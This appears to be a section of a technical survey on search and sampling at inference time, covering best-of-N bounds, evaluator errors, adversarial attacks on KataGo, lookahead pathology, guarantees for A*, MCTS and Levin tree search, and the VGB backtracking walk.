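Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved a general bound of this kind. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the true reward of best-of-N falls short of a good policy's by at most about

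C / N + ε · √N

C is large when the policy rarely produces the answers that the good policy would, and ε² is the evaluator's mean squared error on the policy's answers. As N grows, the samples are more likely to include a good answer, which shrinks the first term, but also more likely to include one that the evaluator badly overrates, which increases the second. The sum is smallest when N is around (C/ε)^(2/3). With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, that is about 100 samples, and making the evaluator's errors a tenth as large would raise it only to about 460.

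The bound describes the worst case. Huang and colleagues constructed examples in which best-of-N deteriorates at this rate, but many evaluators will do better. They also note that the turning point for a particular problem may be impossible to know, so one cannot simply stop sampling there.

Sometimes more sampling makes the evaluator's choice more accurate. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro write up to 200 solutions per problem and judge each one up to 50 times. On problems where at least one solution had the right answer, the model chose a right answer more often as the number of solutions grew, even though there were also more wrong solutions to choose from. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to larger samples containing better-written correct solutions, which are easier to recognize.

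On one problem from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, only one of the 200 solutions was right. It scored 0.98, the best wrong answer scored 0.76, and the most common answer, which 124 solutions gave, scored 0.36. With another round of direct comparisons between close contenders, the method solved 8 of 15 problems from the examination, while majority voting over 200 solutions solved 4. This is a small set, and each result comes from a single run. Still, the results show that the outcome depends on the highest-scoring solutions. More sampling helps if the best correct solutions outscore the best wrong ones, and hurts if they don't.

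### Superhuman Go programs with blind spots

Go provides a test with much stronger evaluators. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, combines a learned policy and evaluator with Monte Carlo tree search, as AlphaZero did. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent specifically to beat it. The opponent lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 percent for most of the game, and this estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

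The opponent isn't good at Go in general and loses to amateurs. A Go expert on the team learned the trick from its games and, without computer help, beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90 percent of the time.

Search reduced the problem but did not remove it, as the opponent's results show. The last two rows rest on 50 games each.

| Visits in KataGo's search per move | Games the opponent won |
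|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

KataGo already plays far better than the best humans with 4,096 visits. With 10 million, a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. More search made its evaluations of the decisive positions more accurate. But the evaluator also guides the search, so if it is wrong about the positions leading up to the capture, the search may give few visits to the moves that would reveal the danger.

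Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses and trained new opponents against each one.

| Defense | Visits per move | Games a new opponent won |
|---|---|---|
| Training on examples of the ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
| Replacing the evaluator's network with a different type, a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

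Retraining worked well against attacks the program had already met, but variations on them still succeeded, though people can handle them all easily. Extra search helped more in some cases than in others. In one case, an opponent trained against the second defense won 81 percent of games when the program used 512 visits, but only 4 percent when it used 4,096.

The opponents needed a lot of computation to find these weaknesses, and KataGo's users had apparently not exploited them in years of play. Even without an opponent looking for weaknesses, a search over reasoning steps can run into an evaluator's blind spots, because it compares many candidates and selects those with the highest scores.

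### When looking further ahead makes decisions worse

In the early 1980s, researchers found artificial games in which deeper search led to worse moves, even when no opponent targeted the program's weaknesses. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) traces the result to work by Beal, Nau and Pearl. They studied minimax search, which scores the positions at a fixed depth and passes the values back up the tree, taking the highest value among the next positions on the program's turn and the lowest on the opponent's.

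Suppose each position offers two moves and is either won or lost for the player to move. A position is lost only if both moves lead to positions that are won for the other player. If the evaluator is wrong about 10 percent of positions, it evaluates both resulting positions correctly with probability 0.9², or 0.81. Looking one move ahead therefore raises the error rate on lost positions from 10 to 19 percent.

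The search makes fewer errors on won positions, because one good move is enough to win. But in a game where the values of neighboring positions are independent, this does not offset the extra errors on lost positions. If 61.8 percent of positions are won, the only share that stays the same at every depth, the overall error rate rises from 10 percent without search to 14 percent when searching two moves deep and 19 percent at four.

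The calculation assumes that the two positions' values are independent, that the evaluator's errors are too, and that the evaluator is no more accurate near the end of the game. These assumptions don't hold in chess, where a strong position usually leads to other strong positions, so each score below it is evidence for the others. As Plaat (1996) explains in his doctoral thesis, *Research Re: Search & Re-search*, minimax works well only when the values of a position and its successors are strongly correlated, and several studies have found that deeper search is associated with better play in real game programs.

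Some games also end early, and a program can recognize those results exactly. *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (Abramson, 1985) compared two evaluators in the same game. Deeper search made decisions worse with the evaluator that recognized wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not with the one that recognized them at various levels.

*Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* reports a broader explanation by Nau and colleagues from 2010, in which the effect is strongest when each position has many moves, nearby positions have unrelated values, and the evaluator can give only a few different scores. The effect is uncommon in real games, although it occurs in some parts of chess.

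A search over reasoning steps has no opponent's turns, so if it passes maximums up the tree, the value at the top is the largest score at the bottom, and the optimizer's curse applies again. Similarity between neighboring states helps here too, but less if the evaluator's errors on those states are also similar. If the evaluator scores a false step too high, it may do the same for every state that builds on that step.

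### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to rely less on extreme scores. Huang and colleagues' method, InferenceTimePessimism, samples N answers and calculates a threshold from their scores. It discards answers that score below the threshold and picks among the rest at random, with probabilities proportional to how far their scores exceed it. A larger setting, β, makes the choice more cautious. With scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 and β = 0.1, the threshold is 0.55, and the first two answers have probabilities of 87.5 and 12.5 percent. With β = 0.3, the threshold falls to 0.2, and the top answer's probability drops to 58 percent.

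For a fixed β, the guarantee does not weaken as N grows, and with the right β the method achieves the best worst-case result possible with an evaluator of that accuracy. Huang and colleagues compared it with best-of-N on GSM8K, using 8,192 samples from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single attempt.

| Evaluator (parameters) | Best-of-N | InferenceTimePessimism |
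|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ARMO-RM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The cautious method prevented a loss with the weakest evaluator but made no clear difference with the two strongest. The comparison also favors the cautious method, because Huang and colleagues chose the best β for it while keeping N fixed for best-of-N. Finding a good β takes extra work, and the method sometimes passes over a right answer that the evaluator has scored correctly.

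Penalties for uncertain scores, such as the one in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, involve a similar trade-off. They make a search less likely to choose a step because of a noisy score, but they also lower the rank of unusual steps that are correct. They also counteract the exploration bonus in Monte Carlo tree search. One way to use both is to explore uncertain steps during the search and apply the penalty only when choosing the final answer.

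Using several evaluators helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. In the harder example above, where 0.1 percent of attempts are correct, suppose a second evaluator also accepts every correct solution and 2 percent of incorrect ones. If its mistakes are independent of the first one's, requiring both to accept raises the chance that an accepted solution is correct from 5 to 71 percent. If it instead accepts half of the incorrect solutions that the first accepted, the chance rises only to 9 percent.

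Real evaluators often make the same mistakes. When Kong and colleagues required eight approvals of a proof from the same model instead of one, the share of invalid proofs that passed fell only from 23 to 15 percent. If the errors had been independent, the share would have fallen close to zero. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), cited by Huang and colleagues, found that groups of reward models reduce this kind of failure but "do not eliminate" it. Each additional evaluator also has to process every state, which multiplies the computation needed for scoring.

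The search can also sample fewer solutions or stay closer to the policy's usual output. This limits how many of the evaluator's mistakes it can find, but also how many rare correct solutions. When Gao and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning, they tested a penalty for moving away from the original policy. The penalty had the same effect on the true score as stopping the training early, and did not improve that score at a given distance from the original policy.

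Developers can retrain the evaluator to remove the mistakes they know about. In the Go experiments with repeated attack and retraining, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defense, and the final program still had weaknesses. When a problem can be stated formally, a proof assistant can check the result by fixed rules, so developers don't have to anticipate the evaluator's mistakes.

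## What search theorems guarantee and what they assume

Researchers have proved guarantees for several kinds of tree search. These guarantees concern four different things:

- Completeness: the search finds a solution if there is one.
- Optimality: the solution it returns is the best one, such as the shortest.
- Bounded effort: the search finishes within a stated number of steps.
- Correctness: the answer it returns is right.

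The theorems in this section cover the first three. None establishes correctness, because each assumes a test that identifies a solution when the search reaches one. That test is trivial in a sliding-tile puzzle, but for a language model's answer to an open question, the only test available may be a learned evaluator or a marker showing that the model has stopped writing.

| Method | Finds a solution if one exists | Returns the best one | Limits the effort |
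|---|---|---|---|
| A* with estimates that are never too high | Yes | Yes | No |
| Weighted A* with the same estimates | Yes | Within a factor w | No |
| Monte Carlo tree search with true rewards | Eventually | Eventually | Not usefully in the worst case |
| Levin tree search | Yes, if the policy gives it a nonzero probability | No | Yes |
| Policy-guided heuristic search | Yes, under the same condition | No | Yes |
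| Levin tree search over sampled text | Only a finished answer, right or wrong | No | Yes |

Beam search offers neither completeness nor optimality, because it can discard every path to a solution.

### A* and estimates that are never too high

A* gives each state n the score f(n) = g(n) + h(n), where g is the cost of the path so far and h is an estimate of the remaining cost. It keeps states in a queue, repeatedly removes and expands the one with the lowest score, and stops when the state it removes is a solution. *Policy-Guided Heuristic Search with Guarantees* (Orseau and Lelis, 2021) gives the standard result that A* returns a lowest-cost solution if h is admissible, meaning it never exceeds the true remaining cost.

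To prove this, let C be the cost of the cheapest solution. Until the search returns that solution, the queue contains some state on the path to it. Because h never overestimates the remaining cost, that state's score is at most C. A more expensive solution has a score equal to its own cost, which is above C, so the search cannot take it from the queue first.

Suppose two routes are each one step from a solution. Route A has cost 2 so far and 3 remaining, and route B has cost 3 so far and 3 remaining. With exact estimates, their scores are 5 and 6, so the search follows A and returns a solution of cost 5. Now suppose a learned evaluator estimates A's remaining cost as 5. A's score rises to 7, so the search follows B, finds a solution of cost 6 and stops with A still in the queue.

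An estimate that is too low only makes the search slower. If the estimate for B were 0 and the one for A were exact, the search would expand B first and put its solution of cost 6 in the queue. It would then expand A, whose score is 5, and return the lower-cost solution.

A weaker guarantee holds if the overestimates are limited. If h never exceeds w times the true remaining cost, with w at least 1, the solution costs at most w · C. The proof is the same, except that the state on the cheapest path now has a score of at most w · C. In the example, the estimate of 5 is 5/3 of the true value, so the solution can cost at most 5 · 5/3, or about 8.3. It actually costs 6.

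Weighted A* deliberately inflates an admissible h by a weight w > 1 and scores each state by g + w · h. This guarantees a solution within a factor w of the best and usually takes less work than A*. Orseau and Lelis compared the two methods on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. A* expanded about 8,700 states per solved puzzle, and its solutions averaged 32.7 moves. Weighted A* with w = 1.5 expanded about 3,700 states, and its solutions averaged 34.5 moves. The estimates came from a neural network and were not guaranteed to be admissible, so neither method's guarantee strictly applied.

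The same problem arises in reasoning. Nobody can check that a neural network never overestimates the remaining cost, and many process reward models estimate a chance of success instead. Even with a perfect estimate, A* minimizes cost, and the shortest line of reasoning may not be the correct one.

### What Monte Carlo tree search converges to

*Bandit Based Monte-Carlo Planning* (Kocsis and Szepesvári, 2006) introduced the UCT rule and presented a proof that it is consistent, meaning that its estimates approach the true values with enough descents. They do so because the exploration bonus keeps bringing the search back to neglected steps.

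Convergence is hard to prove because the search keeps changing its choices lower in the tree. *POLY-HOOT* (2020) explains that the rewards passed up to a state therefore drift over time, while standard results assume a fixed distribution. Shah (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, called the 2006 proof incomplete because it assumes that large errors become exponentially unlikely as visits accumulate, which probably isn't true with UCT's logarithmic bonus. Shah proved convergence for a bonus that grows as a power of the number of visits, and noted that AlphaGo's successors use a similar form. According to *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), later work extended this result to problems where the same action can have different outcomes.

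Convergence can take a very long time. In *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, Coquelin and Munos (2007) constructed a tree that misleads the search at every level. At each state on a chain, the search can leave or continue. If the chain has 20 steps, leaving at the first state earns 0.95, leaving at the second earns 0.90, and so on down to 0. Continuing to the end earns 1. Until the search finds that reward, every result from continuing suggests that leaving earlier would have been better.

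*Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrected the proofs and extended them to the PUCT rule used by AlphaZero. With equal priors and an exploration constant of 4, a state on this chain gets m visits only after its parent has had at least (m/40)². For a deep state to get 10,000 visits, its parent needs 62,500, the state above that needs 2.4 million, and the next one needs 3.7 billion. By the paper's formula, reaching the end of the chain takes at least 2^256 descents, or about 10^77. (The paper gives 2^2048, apparently because it used natural logarithms where the formula has base 2.) A breadth-first search, which expands the tree level by level, would need about two million expansions.

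A program could avoid this trap by never revisiting finished paths, so the proof assumes that the tree continues indefinitely. A single misleading reward can also slow the search greatly. In *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search*, Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2024) analyze a tree with two equally likely choices at every state. Suppose one of the first two states gives a reward of 0.5 and the only solution is 20 steps deep on the other side. An AlphaZero-style search with an exploration constant of 2 needs at least 69 billion visits, while breadth-first search again needs about two million.

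These are worst cases, and *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) points out that they don't explain why UCT succeeds in Go with a limited number of descents. To protect against them, Coquelin and Munos proposed a safer rule with much larger bonuses near the root. But this rule explores almost uniformly for a time that grows exponentially with depth, even if every path on one side earns 0 and every path on the other earns 1.

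All of these results assume that the search receives true rewards. Systems such as AlphaZero replace most of the rewards with a learned evaluator's scores, and Orseau and Lelis warn that the convergence guarantee may then fail. At best, the search converges on whatever the evaluator scores highest. Suppose a tree contains two finished answers, a right one that scores 0.7 and a wrong one that scores 0.8. With true rewards of 1 and 0, the share of visits to the right answer would approach 100 percent, but with the evaluator's scores, the share to the wrong answer does. More search identifies the higher-scoring answer more reliably but adds no information about which answer is right.

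If a program can check finished answers exactly, the search can use the results as true rewards, but every reward is 0 until the search finds its first solution. Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018) point out in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* that Monte Carlo tree search explores uniformly when it has no other guidance.

### Levin tree search

Orseau, Lattimore and their co-authors proposed Levin tree search, which uses only the policy's probabilities and needs no evaluator. It is named after Leonid Levin's 1973 work on universal search. For each state, let d be its depth, with the root at depth 0, and let π be the product of the probabilities of the steps leading to it. The search always expands the state with the smallest d/π. More probable paths therefore get priority, but a path's priority gradually falls as it gets longer.

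If a solution has depth d and probability π, the search reaches it or another solution within 1 + d/π expansions. The proof goes as follows:

1. Call the solution's ratio c, so c = d/π. Adding a step increases the depth and cannot increase the probability, so the ratio never falls along a path. Every state that the search expands before the solution therefore has a ratio of at most c.
2. The expanded states form a tree. Apart from the root, each of them lies on a path to one of the ends of this tree, so their number is at most the sum of the depths of the ends.
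3. Each end has a depth of at most c times its probability, because its ratio is at most c.
4. The probabilities of the ends add up to at most 1, because each state divides its probability among its continuations. The depths therefore add up to at most c, and the root adds one more expansion.

The table shows this bound for solutions in which every step has the same probability.

| Probability of each step | Solution 4 steps deep | Solution 20 steps deep |
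|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 165 |
| 0.5 | 65 | 21 million |
| 0.1 | 40,001 | 2 × 10²¹ |

Without the root, the bounds for four steps are 64 at a probability of 0.5 and 40,000 at 0.1. Published figures can differ because Orseau and Lelis use (d + 1)/π, which gives 80 and 50,000. Orseau, Hutter and Lelis use the form in the table and also prove a tighter bound, the sum of 1/π over all the states on the path. For four steps, this bound is 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 at 0.5 and 11,111 at 0.1. A full tree with two choices at every state also has 31 states down to depth four, so when the two choices are equally likely, the guarantee is no better than searching every state to that depth.

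Dividing by the probability alone would not work. Suppose one first step has a probability of 0.5 and leads to an endless chain in which each state has only one continuation. Every state on the chain keeps a probability of 0.5, so a search that always took the most probable state would never leave it. A language model that repeats the same sentence with near certainty can produce a similar chain. With d/π, the states on the chain have ratios of 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on. A solution of depth 2 and probability 0.25 has a ratio of 8, so the search reaches it after at most a few steps along the chain.

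The guarantee depends on the policy. If the policy gives one necessary step a probability of 0.0001, that step alone multiplies the ratio by 10,000. One remedy is to mix the policy with one that gives every move equal probability. If both get half the weight, the bound is at most twice the better of their separate bounds. This remedy is hard to apply to open text because there is no list of possible steps.

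Repeated sampling needs about as many steps on average as Levin tree search guarantees in the worst case. A solution with a probability of 1/16 takes 16 attempts on average, or 64 steps if each attempt is four steps long, but an unlucky run of sampling can take longer.

Sampling is far better than Levin tree search when there are many solutions, because their probabilities add up. Suppose a tree has two equally likely choices at each step, and half of all 20-step paths lead to a solution. Sampling takes two attempts on average, or 40 steps, while Levin tree search expands at least a million states before it reaches depth 20. This matters for text because a model can word one correct argument in thousands of ways, each with a tiny probability.

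In 2018, Orseau and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 Sokoban levels with a neural network as the policy. The last row shows results for a conventional planner that uses no learned policy.

| Method | Levels solved | Total expansions |
|---|---|---|
| One sampled attempt per level | 669 | 0.09 million |
| Up to 200 sampled attempts per level | 881 | 5.8 million |
| Levin tree search | 1,000 | 6.6 million |
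| Levin tree search, policy mixed with 1% uniform noise | 1,000 | 5.0 million |
| LAMA planner | 1,000 | 3.2 million |

Here Levin tree search clearly beat repeated sampling with similar effort. Both methods could recognize a solution exactly, but Levin tree search could also skip positions it had already reached by another route. It needed 2.7 million expansions for 998 levels and 3.9 million for the other two. The policy had learned only from levels it could solve in a single attempt, which may explain why it gave such poor guidance on the hardest ones.

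### Adding a heuristic to the policy

Levin tree search is hard to beat by much without information beyond the policy. Orseau and Lelis proved that for any policy and any search algorithm, there are trees on which the search needs almost as many steps as the Levin bound.

They therefore added a heuristic. Their policy-guided heuristic search expands the state with the smallest

η · g / π

where g is the cost of the path so far. The factor η is at least 1 and estimates how much more search it will take to get from this state to a solution. If η is 1 everywhere and each expansion costs 1, the method becomes Levin tree search.

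The bound on effort depends on the quality of η. If η is 1 along the path to the solution and 10 everywhere else, the bound falls to just over a tenth of its value without a heuristic. If η is 10 along that path and 1 everywhere else, the bound is ten times as large as without a heuristic. An evaluator's mistakes can make this search much slower, but they cannot remove a solution from the tree as long as η is finite.

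Any admissible estimate h for A* can be converted into a factor that never makes the bound worse. States are then ranked by (g + h)/π, which ignores the probability that the path will lose over its remaining steps. A second version assumes that the remaining steps will be about as probable as the earlier ones. For a state with cost 3, probability 0.125 and an estimated 2 steps to go, the first version gives an effort of 5/0.125 = 40, while the second gives a final probability of 0.5⁵, or about 0.03, and an effort of 160. The second estimate is often more realistic, but it can be too high, so the stronger guarantee no longer applies.

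Orseau and Lelis compared the methods on three kinds of puzzle, including one from the video game The Witness. Each program started with no knowledge of the puzzles and learned by solving training problems for a week. The table shows how many of 1,000 test problems each solved.

| Search | Learned guidance | Sokoban | The Witness | Sliding tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUCT | Both | 229 | 1,000 | 0 |
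| Greedy best-first search | Heuristic | 914 | 290 | 0 |
| A* | Heuristic | 995 | 878 | 3 |
| Weighted A* | Heuristic | 1,000 | 999 | 1,000 |
| Levin tree search | Policy | 1,000 | 1,000 | 9 |
| Policy-guided heuristic search, cautious | Both | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4 |
| Policy-guided heuristic search, bolder | Both | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Greedy best-first search, which relies only on the heuristic, did badly on The Witness, where a good heuristic was hard to learn. A* also uses a heuristic but did much better because it counts the cost of the path so far as well. On the sliding tiles, the cautious version, which has the stronger guarantee, solved only 4 problems, while the bolder version solved all of them. The bolder version is designed to keep the search short rather than the solution, and its solutions averaged 224 moves, compared with 130 for weighted A*.

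PUCT did poorly partly because it runs slowly, since it has to return to the root for every expansion. The programs tested had also learned from scratch, and a PUCT search with a well-trained policy and evaluator could do much better.

Orseau, Hutter and Lelis developed a variant for problems with hints along the way. Suppose a tree has two choices at every state and one solution at depth 100. Searching the whole tree takes about 2^100 steps. If hints mark 1,000 states at depth 50, and the solution lies below one of them, finding all the marked states and then searching below each one takes about 2^61 steps.

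√LTS in effect starts a Levin search at every state and divides the effort among these searches by weight. A useful hint can make the search exponentially faster, while a misleading one uses only its share of the effort. On the 20-step chain that traps Monte Carlo tree search, √LTS needs at most 22 million steps. The weights could come from a learned evaluator, but the paper leaves learning them to future work.

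The example also shows why guaranteeing a near-shortest solution can require more search. If a shorter solution might lie away from the hints, the search has to explore the parts of the tree without hints to rule this out. Orseau, Hutter and Lelis prove that in some trees this takes exponentially longer than finding any solution.

### Levin tree search over a language model's text

*Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts* (Pendurkar and Sharon, 2026) applies Levin tree search to reasoning steps. The language model is the policy, and its probabilities guide the search, which saves the compute an evaluator would use to score states. The program samples up to three next steps from a state, removes duplicates, and always expands the state with the smallest d/π. It stops at the first finished answer.

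Levin tree search compares states from different parts of the tree, so it uses the sampled steps' original probabilities. Rescaling them to add up to 1, as ReSCALE does, would distort the comparison. If the model gave each of three sampled steps a probability of 0.01, rescaling would raise each to about 0.33, making them look better than a step elsewhere that the model gave 0.3.

The original theorem does not apply directly, because sampling leaves out most of the steps the model could have written. Pendurkar and Sharon prove a version for the sampled tree. The number of expansions before the search reaches a finished answer is at most the smallest d/π among the finished answers in that tree (plus one for the root, if the root has depth 0). Multiplying this bound by the number of steps sampled per state limits how many steps the model has to write.

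A "finished answer" here is any state where the model has ended its solution, right or wrong. Suppose the sampled tree contains a wrong answer two steps deep, at probability 0.5 per step, and a right answer four steps deep, at probability 0.1 per step. Their ratios of depth to path probability are 8 and 40,000. The theorem guarantees that the search finishes within nine expansions, but the search will return the wrong answer. The guarantee holds even if the sampled tree contains no right answer.

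Pendurkar and Sharon compared Levin tree search with a guided depth-first search, which follows the best-looking step as far as it goes before trying another. Depth-first search can waste much of the budget on an early choice that was nearly a tie. Suppose two first steps have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, and each leads to two equally likely continuations. Depth-first search explores everything below the first step before it tries the second. In Levin tree search, the second step has a depth-to-probability ratio of 2.0 and the continuations of the first have ratios of 7.8, so the search tries the second step before going deeper.

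They tested four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were planning how to rearrange blocks, sorting five numbers by swaps, and answering PrOntoQA logic questions, for which the whole chain of reasoning had to match the reference. The table shows the results for the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B, with enough budget for the depth-first search to finish every problem.

| Task | Levin tree search | Guided depth-first search |
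|---|---|---|
| Blocks, 2 steps | 33.3% | 20.0% |
| Blocks, 4 steps | 28.6% | 19.0% |
| Blocks, 8 steps | 10.6% | 4.6% |
| Blocks, 12 steps | 6.5% | 0.0% |
| Sorting | 47.0% | 47.0% |
| PrOntoQA | 70.4% | 49.0% |

Levin tree search was never less accurate across all 28 combinations of model and task. In separate tests with a 3-billion-parameter model, beam search did about as well on the two-step block problems but fell behind on harder tasks because it used up its budget too quickly. Depth-first search was slightly ahead at one intermediate budget.

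The study did not include majority voting or best-of-N, so it doesn't show that tree search was a better use of compute than repeated sampling. It does show that the policy's probabilities can guide a search at least as well as a small model's judgments of its own steps. Accuracy is still low on most tasks.

Pendurkar and Sharon also varied the temperature, but only in the calculation of d/π, using the four-step block problems and the 3-billion-parameter model. A low temperature makes a model's probabilities more extreme, and a high one makes them more even. At 0.01, the search behaved like depth-first search. It had the best accuracy after five seconds, 4.5 percent, but leveled off at about 8.5 percent. Temperatures from 0.5 to 1.5 gave less than 4 percent after five seconds but 10.5 to 12 percent after twenty. At 2.0, the search spread its effort so widely that it reached only about 2 percent.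 A very low temperature pushes the probability of the most likely path toward 1, so the theorem guarantees that the search will reach the end of that path quickly if the path is in the sampled tree. In this test, however, the searches at 0.5 to 1.5 explored more widely and eventually found more right answers.

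## Backtracking when the evaluator is only roughly right

A learned evaluator is never exactly right, so a useful guarantee has to specify how wrong it may be. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) consider scores within a fixed factor of the true value, for instance between half and twice that value. They prove that a program can make up for such errors by sometimes going back a step, provided it can check finished answers exactly.

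### Sampling good answers in the right proportions

Most of the searches described so far try to find a single answer with the best score. Rohatgi and colleagues instead want to draw answers at random, each with a probability proportional to

(probability under the policy) × (reward)

Suppose right answers earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0. The policy writes only two right answers, A with probability 6 percent and B with probability 3 percent. The goal is then to return A two-thirds of the time and B one-third of the time. Sampling until an exact checker accepts an answer achieves this, but for long texts it can take an astronomical number of attempts.

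With exact values, a program could sample solutions in one pass, each with probability proportional to its reward times its probability under the policy. Here, the value V of a state is the average reward of the policy's completions from that state, which is the success rate if rewards are 0 or 1. At each state, the program picks a next step with probability proportional to P · V, where P is the step's probability under the policy and V is the value of the state it leads to.

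Knowing only whether a state is solvable is not enough to sample correct answers with the right probabilities. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example, shown here for three digits. The policy writes 0s and 1s with equal probability, and every string except 111 is correct. Each of the seven correct strings should come up a seventh of the time, but a program that rejects a digit only when no correct string can follow will return 110 a quarter of the time and each of the other six an eighth of the time.

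Rohatgi and colleagues prefer sampling partly because it preserves the variety of the policy's output, and partly because earlier experiments suggest that it copes better with imperfect evaluators. They also show that looking for the highest score can fail even when every value is exact. In a 20-digit version of their example, the policy again writes 0s and 1s with equal probability:

- A string that starts with 1 always earns 1/512.
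- A string that starts with 0 earns 1 if its last ten digits are all 0, and nothing otherwise.

Starting with 1 has a value of 1/512 and starting with 0 has a value of 1/1,024, and these values stay the same until the tenth digit. A beam search that keeps up to 512 states therefore discards every string that starts with 0, and its reward is 1/512. Sampling starts with 0 a third of the time, and the exact values then guide it to the ending that earns 1, so its average reward is above 1/3. In other problems, maximizing does better than sampling.

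The beam search would succeed here if it scored each state by the reward of its best continuation instead of the average reward across its continuations. But most evaluators learn the average, because that is what rollouts estimate.

### How small errors build up

Real evaluators give only an approximation, V̂, of the exact score V. If a program samples step by step using V̂, small errors can add up over a long text.

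In the first counterexample of Rohatgi and colleagues, the policy writes the letters *a*, *b* and *c* with equal probability, and a string is correct if it contains no *c*, so *a* and *b* should be equally common in correct strings. If the evaluator overestimates every state ending in *a* by 10 percent, the program writes *a* with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4 percent. All its strings are still correct, but their proportions drift away from the target. The table gives this drift as the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of answers. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for those with no overlap.

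| Length of the string | Expected number of a's (target) | Distance from the target |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.4 (50) | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 524 (500) | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 5,238 (5,000) | 0.98 |

The distance at first grows with the square root of the text's length. For the distance to stay small, the evaluator would have to become more accurate as texts get longer.

In the second counterexample, the score arrives one step late. Each 1 in a string of binary digits multiplies the string's reward by e (about 2.7). The policy writes both digits equally often, so in the target distribution 73 percent of the digits are 1s. The evaluator gives each state the true value of the state before it. These scores are always within a factor of 2 of the true values, but they are the same for both possible next digits, so they don't help the program choose. It writes 1s only half the time, as the policy does on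 its own. The missing information becomes available one step later, when the program can use it only by going back.

Errors do not build up in this way if the scores are consistent, meaning that each state's score equals the average score of its continuations, weighted by the policy's probabilities. Training an evaluator to predict each score separately does not enforce this condition.

### VGB, a random walk that can step back

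Botta and colleagues had tried erasing the last few tokens when an evaluator rejected a text, but they had to set by hand how many tokens to erase and how often. In VGB, the method of Rohatgi and colleagues, the evaluator's scores determine the probability of stepping back. VGB generalizes a random walk that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum published in 1989 for sampling solutions to combinatorial problems.

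The walk starts at the root of the tree and repeats the following:

1. With probability 1/2, stay at the current state. (This rule is there for the proof.)
2. Otherwise, give the previous state a weight equal to the current state's score, V̂.
3. Give each possible next step the weight P · V̂, where V̂ is the score of the state it leads to.
4. Move to one of these states with probability proportional to its weight.

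After a set number of moves, the program returns the current state if it is a finished answer and starts again if it isn't.

Suppose the current state has a score of 0.4 and three possible next steps. If the walk moves, the probabilities are as follows.

| Move | Policy's probability | Score | Weight | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back | – | 0.4 | 0.40 | 51% |
| Step A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 38% |
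| Step B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 8% |
| Step C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 3% |

With exact values, the weights of the next steps would add up to the current state's score, and the walk would go back half the time. It goes back more often when the weights add up to less than that score. If step A scored 0.1 instead of 0.6, the chance of going back would rise to 75 percent.

VGB handles the late score by backtracking. A digit affects the score too late to guide the choice of that digit, but soon enough for VGB to undo it. In the middle of a string, VGB goes back 65 percent of the time after writing a 0, but only 41 percent of the time after writing a 1.

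Wrong scores for unfinished states don't change the final proportions among finished answers. Let π be the probability that the policy writes a given path from the root. In the long run, the walk moves between a parent and its child equally often in both directions, at a rate proportional to π · V̂ for the child. The time it spends at a state is proportional to the sum of these rates over all the state's links. A finished answer links only to its parent, so its share of the time is proportional to its probability under the policy times its exact reward, as intended. The wrong scores do change how long the walk spends at unfinished states.

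### What the main theorem guarantees

The theorem assumes exact rewards for finished answers and, for every unfinished state,

V / (1 + ε) ≤ V̂ ≤ (1 + ε) · V

Let H be the number of steps in a full answer and δ the distance from the target that one is willing to accept. Leaving out constants and some logarithms, the walk needs about

H² · (1 + ε)⁴ · log(1/δ)

moves. It is then at a finished answer with probability at least 1 / (8(1 + ε)H), and the distribution of those answers is within a total variation distance of δ from the target. Since most runs may end at an unfinished state, the program may have to repeat the walk about H times, for a total of about H³ moves. Making the walk stay longer at finished answers reduces this to about H².

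The distance δ can be made as small as one likes for any length, even with ε fixed. Larger errors slow the search but don't worsen its results. Scores within a factor of 2 multiply the bound on the number of moves by 16, and scores within a factor of 10 multiply it by 10,000. In the example with the letters a, b and c, repeated sampling would need about 4 × 10¹⁷ attempts on average to write one correct string of 100 letters, while VGB's bound grows only as a power of the length.

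How long each move takes depends on the policy. If a step is a single token, the program can score every possible next token. If a step is a line of text, the program has to sample lines and accept or reject them, which takes longer when the policy rarely generates the lines that good answers need.

The scores are assumed to be 0 if and only if the policy cannot succeed from the state being scored.

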